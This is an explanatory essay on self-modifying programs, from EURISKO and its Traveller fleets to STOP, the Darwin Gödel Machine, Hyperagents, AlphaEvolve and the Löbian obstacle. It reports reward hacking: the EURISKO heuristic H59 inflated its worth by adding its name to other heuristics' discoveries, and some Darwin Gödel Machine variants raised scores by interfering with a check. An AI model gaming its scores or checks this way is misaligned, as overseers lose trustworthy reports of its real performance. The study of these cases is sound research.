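Lenat describes one change that EURISKO made to a heuristic called H12. EURISKO had used H12 successfully many times, and another heuristic recommended trying to generalise anything with such a record. H12 had a quick test of whether it might be relevant, followed by a more careful one. The quick test joined its conditions with AND, and EURISKO replaced this with OR, so that meeting any one condition was enough. The new version passed the quick test much more often, but it passed the careful test no more often than H12 had, so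 the change achieved nothing.

EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented it. One ruled out replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, another generalising the quick test, and a third changing the main connective in any slot. Most were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the first and a variant of the second. If these did prevent similar mistakes, this was a small case of recursive self-improvement.

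When EURISKO changed deeper parts of its own code, it usually introduced bugs. Its main control loop was also a record that it could rewrite, but Lenat reports that rewriting it always caused bugs. EURISKO also found that one Lisp equality test was faster than another, and substituted it in parts of its own code. The faster test checks whether two things are the same object in memory, while the slower one checks whether they have the same contents. Most of these substitutions introduced bugs, although a few changes of this kind improved the program. Lenat compared a large program to thousands of pieces in an unstable equilibrium, which almost any random change will upset.

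EURISKO's results in mathematics were mixed. After about 500 hours, it had considered another 1,000 concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and people later agreed with those ratings. The 200 included 11 valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful new rule about sets or numbers.

### The Traveller fleets

EURISKO's most famous success was in a war game, *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, under more than 100 pages of rules. A ship had about 50 adjustable parameters, so ten possible values for each would allow about 10⁵⁰ designs.

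Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, and gave EURISKO a conventional fleet of 20 large ships to start from. The program altered the fleet, simulated a battle, and looked for differences between the winner and the loser that it could turn into a design rule. Its changes were random at first, but it soon used the rules it had found to guide them. One rule favoured designs that were almost extreme.

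EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Almost all the other players entered about 20 ships, each fairly agile and lightly armoured, with one huge gun. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost 5. That left 81 ships against 15, and three more exchanges left 46 against 1. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

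Lenat calls the program's discoveries loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Most human players designed ships that would have made sense in real life. Lenat thought the program benefited from having few preconceptions about good fleets.

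It is hard to say how much of this was the program's own work. About every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat removed heuristics that he thought were invalid and rewarded the ones he liked. The project used 1,300 hours, so he probably did this about 100 times. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. The journalist George Johnson also wrote that the program had some help from its inventor. But the split is only Lenat's impression, since he doesn't report comparing the results with a run in which he left the program alone.

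Other people can now run EURISKO, according to seveno4's *EURISKO*, a repository of the recovered source code. They may not be able to repeat the fleet experiment, because the code for it may be missing. The full title of the announcement, *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, has a question mark after "Traveller".

### The heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries

EURISKO gave every heuristic a worth between 0 and 1,000, based on how useful it had been. One of the first heuristics the program created, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat could not see why at first, but after monitoring it he found that whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

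EURISKO's heuristics could write to the record the program used to assign credit, so a heuristic that added its name there gained worth without discovering anything. This is an early case of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and it didn't require any intention to cheat.

Samuel had kept his program from redefining success by fixing the piece-advantage term himself. Lenat needed a similar barrier, but EURISKO's heuristics could change any of its code, including an ordinary safeguard. He finally put a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not modify it.

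Whether an exploit counts as reward hacking depends on what the score is for. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so a fleet that won through loopholes served his purpose. If he had wanted to learn about real naval design, the same fleet would have been a failure despite its high score.

EURISKO also produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-created heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. That heuristic was machine-created too, and EURISKO happened to delete it among the first, which ended the problem.

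### Why had AM worked at all?

In a case study of AM, Lenat's first program, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected to research that produced large, impressive programs without making their theoretical content clear. They chose AM because its techniques were "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. This was a serious objection to treating AM as evidence about discovery, because if an important step depended on code that Lenat's thesis did not explain, the published heuristics might not be what made the program work.

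Lenat accepted many of their detailed criticisms. The program's code combined some of the 243 published rules into larger pieces, about 150 in all, some of them very big.

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, gave Lenat's main answer: what a program can discover depends crucially on how it represents its concepts. AM worked by changing Lisp code, and Lisp has close ties to the foundations of mathematics, so many elementary mathematical ideas have short Lisp definitions. A small change to one of these definitions often produced another meaningful idea. On this view, AM was exploring short Lisp programs, and Lenat admitted that this made its success look much more like a fluke.

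Short definitions matter because the number of possible expressions grows quickly with length. A language of 20 words has 20⁴ = 160,000 four-word expressions and 25.6 billion eight-word ones. Suppose a useful idea takes eight words, and five of them form a common phrase. Adding a single word for that phrase shortens the idea to four words. The language now has 21⁴ = 194,481 four-word expressions, so a blind search finds the idea about 130,000 times sooner. EURISKO's specialised slots shortened heuristics in much the same way.

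Lenat and Brown's explanation fits the history well. The same kinds of change worked on AM's short definitions, failed on page-long heuristics, and worked again once the heuristics were split into small slots. But Lenat acknowledged that using the explanation for these cases was circular, because he had drawn it from them. He also regularly removed bad heuristics, which could account for some of EURISKO's success in the fleet contests. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out why it succeeded and why it failed.

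Haase, who went back to the programs, gave another reason for AM's failure. He argued that a discovery program stops if it can't use its new concepts to make further discoveries, as happened with the heuristic that produced numbers. Both explanations may be right, since a concept can be too long for a random change to improve, or in a form the program can't analyse.

### Where better changes could come from

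Lenat listed four things that could have kept AM going: new operations for changing concepts, new heuristics to guide the changes, a new language that made the definitions short again, or a human expert to work with. He considered the last two the most powerful and plausible.

Heuristics helped in another EURISKO project, a simulation in which animals competed and the fittest had mutated offspring. Lenat reports almost no progress when the mutations were random, and rapid progress once EURISKO had heuristics about which changes went well together. A single offspring could then have thicker and whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears, all of which help in the cold.

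EURISKO could not rely on a fixed set of heuristics and slots. It defined a new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found, on average, and Lenat expected it to get bogged down if it ever stopped defining new kinds. He later turned to Cyc, an attempt to give computers a large stock of common-sense knowledge. He had originally planned Cyc as an assistant to EURISKO.

A human expert has some understanding of what a piece of code is for, so the changes they suggest are much less likely to be useless. Programs had no comparable source of changes until language models learned from large amounts of human-written code.

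## How do present-day agents rewrite their own code, and what do they gain?

Present-day agents rewrite their own code by having a language model propose changes. The model can read the existing code, a description of the goal and a record of what went wrong, and then write many lines that work together. Yu and colleagues call language models in this role "intelligent mutation operators". Friedberg's learner, by contrast, replaced single instructions without any information about the program's purpose.

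An edit printed in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model can avoid the problem Minsky saw in Friedberg's machine by making a group of related changes in one step. The agent began with a tool that could change a file only by overwriting all of it. The model added a command that replaces one exact passage and returns an error if the passage is missing or occurs more than once. To do this, it changed the tool's description, its list of inputs, its checks and the routine that carries out the edits, and it also wrote tests for the new command. Most of these changes would have been useless or harmful alone.

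Such edits still fail often. In the main experiment, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code. But EURISKO introduced bugs every time it rewrote its main control loop, so a success rate of about half is a large improvement, and it leaves enough working agents to test and choose among.

### A program that improves programs

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first systems to work this way. The system starts with a short program called an improver, which takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also code, so it can work on itself.

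STOP scores an improver by running it on a set of ordinary programming tasks and averaging the scores of the solutions it produces. In each round, the current improver uses this average to search for a better version of its own code, and the result becomes the next improver. Only the improver's code changes, not the language model, the tasks or the scoring.

The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string is labeled 1 if a hidden set of positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. If the hidden positions are the second and fifth, a string with ones in both is labeled 0. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first three rounds.

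The researchers then took one of the better improvers from these runs and tried it on five other tasks.

| Task | Initial solution | After the original improver | After the improved one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between string grids | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network in two | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
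| The bit puzzle without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved version did better on all five, though only slightly better on the second. GPT-4 had turned a program that asked for suggestions once into one that searched over several rounds. The new program kept the three best solutions so far, sometimes tried a different randomness setting for the model's answers, and stopped after three rounds without progress.

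With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same procedure made the improver worse. Each improver produces its successor, so a bad change can also make the next attempt worse. Zelikman and colleagues point out that progress may not be steady even with a strong model, because an improver that is better at ordinary tasks may not be better at improving itself.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

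The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name partly from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such a proof is practically impossible for a real agent, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a test.

The agent consists of Python code around a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The agent can change any of this code, including its tools, its instructions to the model and the order of its steps. It cannot change the model, the benchmark or the procedure that stores earlier agents and chooses which one to modify next.

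The main benchmark, SWE-bench, consists of problems that people reported in open-source Python projects, with tests that a correct fix must pass. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive, which at first contains only the starting agent.
2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a problem it failed to solve. It chooses one general improvement and describes it as a feature request.
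3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent, its child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the system tests the most promising children on 200 in total.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even when it did worse than its parent.

The choice of parent depends on an agent's score *α*, which is the share of problems it solved, and on *n*, the number of its children that can still edit code:

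weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents that have few children. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probability of choosing that agent. With invented numbers for an archive of three:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 24% |
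| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 11% |

The system is more likely to try B than A, the best agent, because A has already had four working children. Even C has a chance of being chosen, so the search can return to an abandoned line, which is one way to escape local maxima.

### Where the gains came from

The best of the 80 new agents solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench problems, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on part of Polyglot, a set of smaller programming tasks in several languages, using o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the tasks. They then compared the full system with three reduced versions.

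| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in the third row tests how much self-editing contributes. The agents in its archive changed, but the original agent wrote every edit, so a better agent could not make better edits. This version still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. By this comparison, self-editing added the other 11, a little over a third of the total.

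The last row is a weak test of whether the archive is essential, because the version without it continues from its latest working agent even when that agent is worse than its parent. The simple checkers loop would never do this. A version that always returns to the best agent is closer to ordinary hill-climbing, and the full system beat it by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents, so hill-climbing would have dropped both.

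The sizes of these differences are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full Polyglot run three times and got an average of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report no repeats for the reduced versions. The diagnosing model also saw the benchmark's hidden tests, so answers could have leaked into the edits. The researchers read the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

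Many of the gains carried over to other settings. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot set, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent.

But switching to a better model sometimes raised the score more than evolving the agent's code did. On the full Polyglot set, evolution raised the agent's score with o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent already scored 32.0%, and the evolved code added only 1.3 points.

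### Good agents with poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents partly by their scores, on the assumption that agents that are better at programming are also better at modifying themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent's score predicts the best score among its descendants. On a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none, the correlation for the Darwin Gödel Machine was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, a similar self-editing agent, it was 0.44 and 0.27. A high score was therefore weak evidence that an agent was worth modifying.

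Their alternative is to judge an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The system adds up the tests that the whole clade has passed and divides by the number it has attempted. In this invented example, agent A has the better score, but agent B is the better parent:

| | Tests the agent passed | Tests its descendants passed | Clade total |
|---|---|---|---|
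| Agent A | 6 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 15 of 40, or 37.5% |
| Agent B | 4 of 10 | 18 of 30 | 22 of 40, or 55% |

Samuel's backed-up scores similarly judged a position by what followed from it.

The clade measure had correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant, since including it would have put the answer into the prediction. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. If every agent counts equally, the advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller, 0.51 against 0.41 and 0.44.

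The Huxley-Gödel Machine also allocates its tests differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a whole batch of problems, even if the agent fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine tests one agent on one problem at a time, then decides whether to run another test or create another agent. Under its rule, the number of agents grows roughly as the number of tests raised to the power 0.6, giving about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

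As before, the agent's code can change, while the language model, the benchmark and the search procedure stay fixed. All three systems started from the same agent and had 800 tests:

| System | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot | Computing time on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | 572 CPU-hours |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 2,385 CPU-hours |
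| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 347 CPU-hours |

The saving in computing time is more convincing than the higher scores. On the 60-problem SWE-bench subset, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only two more problems than the Darwin Gödel Machine, and SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 tests.

In a longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The search had used those problems to choose its agents, so Wang and colleagues also tested the winning agent on a related set. It solved 83 (40.1%) of the 207 problems there that the search had never used, compared with 72 (34.8%) for the starting agent. Fitting the agent to the original problems can't explain this modest gain.

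### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

A programming agent can use the same skill for its job and for modifying itself, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry will not necessarily get better at editing its own program. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried to remove this limitation in *Hyperagents* (2026). The lead author, Jenny Zhang, had also led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

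A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the job and a meta agent that can propose and make changes to both parts, including its own code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure for reading a log and suggesting an improvement, and the agent could not change it, whereas a hyperagent can. The language model, the tasks, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents remain fixed.

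The new system did about as well as the old one on Polyglot, improving from 8.4% to 26.7%. The researchers then tried two tasks outside ordinary programming. The agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and to write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during its training. They practised on a reward for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would get the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives the median of five runs on a scale from 0 to 1.

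| System | Paper decisions | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 exaggerates the gain in judgement. The researchers acknowledge that the starting agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format. Random guesses of "accept" or "reject" in the right format would score about 0.5, and an existing reviewing program written by people scored 0.63. Hyperagents' results did not differ statistically significantly from those of the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine on either job, so the experiment shows that the system could replace adaptation by hand, but not that it could do better.

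One experiment tested whether the hyperagents had become better at making improvements. The researchers took meta agents from the earlier runs and applied them to a new job, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to improve the same simple task agent, which initially scored 0. The task agent typically still scored 0 after the original meta agent's attempts, but reached 0.62 with meta agents that had experience of the other two jobs. Transferring only an experienced task agent gave a score of 0.10.

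This is the best evidence among these systems for recursive self-improvement, because it measures the ability to find improvements separately from the ability to do the job. Some of that ability came from code the hyperagents had written to track scores and save notes for later versions. In one note, a hyperagent recorded that an earlier version judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, while another was better balanced, and suggested combining them. A note from about 20 minutes later recorded that a correction had gone too far, so the agent was accepting 94% of papers.

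Previous experience may mainly speed up improvement. When the researchers let entire hyperagents keep changing for 200 rounds, those with previous experience reached 0.64 in mathematical grading and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### Code that sped up its own model's training

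AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves programs that people give it but does not directly rewrite itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator that scores results. Language models propose changes, the evaluator runs the changed programs, and the models build on the best correct ones.

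One program AlphaEvolve improved was part of the software for training Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve itself uses. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made that calculation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

This loop could yield only limited gains. Running the calculation 1.23 times as fast cuts its time by about 19%. Since that saved 1% of total training time, the calculation must have taken up only about 5% of it, and even an instant version could save no more than that. Faster training also doesn't by itself make the next model a better programmer. Google could use the saved time for more training, but an extra 1% would probably change little.

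AlphaEvolve's mathematical results were more original. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying a 1969 method twice. Google DeepMind also reports that, on more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%.

### Frozen models, chosen tests and short runs

None of these programs retrained its own language model as part of its search. The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle edit a training script, but Zhang and colleagues left this out because training a model takes so much computing. Its agents therefore found better ways to use a language model that stayed the same.

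Agents may gain less from rewriting their own code as models improve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models need simpler scaffolds on current programming benchmarks, though they expect tools and external memory to remain useful for harder work. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which compares several of these systems, lists saturation of SICA's agent framework as a critical negative result.

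People also chose all the tests. SWE-bench problems are public and probably appear in the training data of many models, which makes high scores harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues therefore tried their winning agent on a more recent set, SWE-bench-Live, where it solved 27.0% of the problems, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader. In a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues found that some variants raised their score by interfering with a check instead of solving the problem.

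The runs were short because testing is expensive. Testing a single agent on 60 SWE-bench problems cost about $350. The full run took about two weeks and $22,000 to produce 80 new agents, which is few compared with the 126,000 games that Chellapilla and Fogel's checkers networks played. Nobody knows whether the scores would have kept rising in a longer run. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another approach, Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its tools while it is solving a software problem.

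### Where does the imagination lie?

Each of these systems combines a language model that proposes changes with a loop that tests them. If imagination is the ability to predict which changes will work, the model is the obvious place to look for it.

STOP provides good evidence for this view, because the same loop was used with three models and helped only with the strongest. The changes also look like the work of human programmers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents learned to replace a passage of text, make several attempts at a problem and choose the best, and take earlier attempts into account. GPT-4 suggested genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, search methods people had described decades earlier. The loop's final choice of one agent out of 81 takes only about 6.3 bits in Ashby's measure, while the model chooses among an enormous number of possible programs every time it writes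 an edit.

GPT-4 may have done more than copy, since its training data ended in 2021 and some of its proposals resembled scaffolds that researchers published later. It could have built those proposals from older ideas, which would still be creative in Boden's sense of combining familiar ideas in a new way.

The case for the loop is that the same model achieves much more inside a good one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits in every version of the SWE-bench experiment, but the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems with the full search and 23.0% when the system always continued from the latest agent. The language model also stayed the same in the hyperagent experiment, where code and notes from earlier runs raised the result from 0 to 0.62. AlphaEvolve needed 15 successive changes to develop the procedure that found its new matrix methods. A model could hardly have recalled these methods,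 since nobody had published them, and the evaluator identified which steps worked.

But a loop can build on a proposal only after the model has made it. The comparisons therefore fit a division of labour in which the model proposes changes and the loop tests them, keeps the good ones and gives the model a better starting point. This division is less clear in the hyperagents, because the model also wrote parts of the loop.

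People wrote the text and code used to train the models, and their judgement shaped the loops. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how much work shaping a loop can take. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small programs that classify a language model's internal activity. It closed about half the gap in test error between their simple starting design and the best possible probe. The researchers designed the test environment, did a small run, checked the results on separate data, and worked out why those results lagged behind the scores AlphaEvolve was optimising. They then ran it again on a larger scale.

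The comparisons can't show how much of the model's contribution depends on human work, because every model compared learned from human text and code. Researchers could answer that question for board games because AlphaZero learned without human games. A comparable test for self-modifying code would need a model that learned to program without human programs.

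## Does a program have to know itself to change itself?

A program can change itself without knowing itself, as long as it can try a change and measure the result. Samuel's checkers program monitored its own errors by calculating delta after every move, but it had no representation of itself as a player. It could not have predicted how a new weight would alter its play, and it could not detect that its learning had become unstable, a problem Samuel noticed and repaired.

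Some researchers would not call this self-improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* defines self-improvement as a system's ability to inspect, evaluate and deliberately modify its own logic and learning mechanisms. The survey therefore classes Samuel's program, whose learning algorithm never changed, as an advanced learning system. Self-improvement in this sense requires self-knowledge because the definition includes inspection. A more informative question is what each kind of self-knowledge lets a program do that it otherwise could not.

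### How a program can contain its own description

A program can change a weight with access to only that weight, but it seems to need a complete description of itself to rewrite all of its code. Such a description looks impossible because, if it is part of the program, it has to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

The mathematician John von Neumann found a way around this by 1948, while working out how a machine could build a copy of itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, explains his design. The machine has a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape that describes all three. The building unit follows the tape as instructions and builds a new set of units. The copying unit then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the new machine gets the duplicate. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because copying something doesn't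 require a description of it.

A change to the tape passes to the next machine and all its descendants. Von Neumann wanted this because he hoped machines would evolve to do harder tasks than their ancestors. His detailed design needed about 200,000 cells on a grid, and nobody ran a version of it on a computer for about forty years.

The same method works in a program of three lines, here in the language Python:

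```
w = 1
s = 'w = %d\ns = %r\nprint(s %% (w + 1, s))'
print(s % (w + 1, s))
```

The second line stores a template for the whole program. The third line fills the template's two gaps, putting the number *w* + 1 in the first and the template itself, in quotation marks, in the second. (In the template, `\n` starts a new line and `%%` produces a single percent sign.) The program prints its own three lines, except that the first now reads `w = 2`. Running the printed version prints another with `w = 3`. The program would print an exact copy of itself if `w` replaced `w + 1` throughout.

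The program both follows the template and copies it, as von Neumann's machine does with its tape. It has a complete description of itself and uses it to write a modified successor, but it contains no information about what *w* is for. It also has no measure of success, so its changes are not improvements.

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved what is now called the recursion theorem. It implies that for any procedure a computer can carry out on the text of a program, such as counting its characters or replacing one of its lines, some program carries out that procedure on its own text. A program can therefore have a complete description of itself without paradox. A present-day coding agent doesn't need Kleene's method to get one, because it can open the files that contain its scaffold.

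Hall used von Neumann's machine in an argument about self-improvement. Engineers had never built a factory that could reproduce itself, but cells do reproduce themselves, so the engineers' failure did not show that self-reproduction was impossible. He suggested that the failure to build a program that improves without limit might be equally weak evidence of impossibility. The analogy is a reasonable reply to someone who claims such a program is impossible, but it gives no method for building one.

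Having a program's full text also doesn't mean knowing what the program will do. Suppose someone claims that a routine can read any program and correctly predict whether it will print 0 or 1. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that applies this routine to its own text and then prints the digit the routine did not predict. The routine is wrong about that program, so no routine can predict every program correctly. Many narrower predictions are still possible, such as whether a checkers program will give up more pieces if it puts a higher weight on mobility.

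### Predicting a change or trying it

Turing (1950) answered critics who said that a machine could never be the subject of its own thought. When a machine is solving the equation *x*² − 40*x* − 11 = 0, he argued, the equation is part of its subject matter. In the same sense, a machine can be its own subject matter, for instance when it helps to write its own programs or predicts the effect of changes to its own structure. He added that a machine could observe the results of its behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. He thought all this was possible in the near future.

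Samuel's program soon did the last thing Turing described, which was to observe its results and make corrections. This requires only a record of what happened. Predicting the effect of an alteration is harder because the program needs a model of itself.

A self-model reduces the number of trials a program needs. If the simple checkers loop could predict the effect of a new weight even roughly, it could skip most of the bad values and use its games to test the promising ones. This saving may not be worth the work of building the model when trials are harmless and need few resources, but prediction may be the only acceptable method when a single trial needs enormous resources or does irreversible damage.

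Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 changes its code only after proving that the change will help. One part of the program works on its task while another searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its complete initial code, its goal and whatever its designer knows about the environment. So this machine does need a complete and correct description of itself, because it has to prove a statement about itself.

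The statement it has to prove is also stricter than "the new code is better than the old code". The machine must prove that switching now leads to more expected reward than continuing with the old code, which might find an even better change later. Suppose a checkers player of this kind has 1,000 games left and wins half of them. Change A would raise its winning rate to 60% but delete the part that searches for proofs. The player could expect 600 wins after making it. If it waits, it will find change B after another 200 games, and B raises the winning rate to 70%. Waiting gives

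200 × 0.5 + 800 × 0.7 = 100 + 560 = 660 wins

so there is no valid proof that A is the better choice, and the player leaves its code alone. Simple hill-climbing would have accepted A immediately. A version of A that kept the proof search and also found B after 200 games would give 120 + 560 = 680 wins, and the player could accept that one if it found the proof.

The guarantee depends on the axioms. A designer can write down the rules of checkers exactly, but nobody can write the axioms needed to prove that a new editing tool will help a language model fix more bugs. Even with perfect axioms, the machine would miss some good changes, because Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements that cannot be proved within it.

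### Can a program trust a successor that reasons as it does?

Proof runs into a further problem when the new version will go on to make decisions of its own. Suppose a program takes an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. Its designers want it to hand control to a faster successor that follows the same rule. The program can't check the successor's future actions one at a time, since it doesn't know which situations will come up. It needs a general argument, which would go like this:

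1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

T can't prove the second step in general, even though it looks obvious. In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb proved that if T proves the sentence "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. The program can therefore establish the second step for a particular action only if T can already prove that this action is safe, in which case the program doesn't need the general argument.

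Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". If we add the statement "P is false" to T, the enlarged system can prove that T does not prove P. But T fails to prove P exactly when adding "P is false" leads to no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

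A program can still trust a successor whose axioms are weaker than its own, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But each handover then loses some strength, so a program that starts ten levels up can hand over only ten times. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle affects only programs that require a general proof. A Gödel machine could run into it when the value of a change depends on what the new version will later do to itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids it by testing each new agent on a set of problems, which gives evidence instead of proof. People also rely on their own reasoning without having proved that it is sound. But success on 60 programming problems is only fairly good evidence about how an agent will do on similar problems, and much weaker evidence about how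 it will handle a kind of decision that none of the 60 required.

### Who should supervise the learning?

Samuel thought about how his program learned, and he diagnosed and repaired its learning when it became unstable. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that an agent must do much of this work itself to keep improving.

Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking or learning. Liu and van der Schaar divide it into knowledge of one's abilities, of the task and of possible ways to learn; planning what to learn next and how; and evaluating whether the plan worked. They call metacognition extrinsic when people fix these decisions in advance, and intrinsic when the agent makes them as it learns. They acknowledge the objection that a person still programmed the agent to reflect, but argue that the distinction depends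 on who controls the learning as it happens, regardless of who wrote the program.

They give two reasons why a fixed procedure eventually fails. It may suit one kind of task and not the next. For example, a method that needs problems with known answers won't work for a skill that has none. It may also stop suiting the agent as the agent changes. If an agent improves faster at solving problems than at checking solutions, a loop that relies on the agent's checking becomes less and less useful.

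Liu and van der Schaar draw their evidence from three earlier systems. STaR trains a language model on its own successful attempts at reasoning problems, using a procedure designed entirely by people. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, keeps track of the skills it has learned and chooses its next task accordingly, but its way of learning a skill stays the same. In Generative Agents, simulated townspeople periodically reflect on their experiences, and this changes their later plans. Liu and van der Schaar see more sustained progress in the systems with more intrinsic control, but they concede that the hypothesis still needs rigorous study.

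The three systems differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show much, and the simulated townspeople weren't trying to get better at solving problems. The comparison within Voyager is more informative because all the agents were learning the same game. Agents that chose their own tasks did better than agents that followed a curriculum designed by experts. In the hyperagent experiments, meta agents that had written their own code for tracking progress also found better changes on a new job. These results support the claim that self-assessment helps, but not the stronger claim in the paper's title that self-improvement requires it.

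Self-assessment can also do harm when it is wrong. Language models often misjudge whether they can do a task, and Liu and van der Schaar note that they can be wrong about which tools they have. Chen and colleagues rank the signals an improvement loop can use, from formal proof checkers, the strongest, to a model's unaided judgement of itself, the weakest. In their survey, the systems that relied on stronger signals improved more. Chen and colleagues also describe an influential finding by Huang and others that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make the answers worse. Self-correction is still somewhat useful when the model is checking an explicit requirement, such as a word limit.

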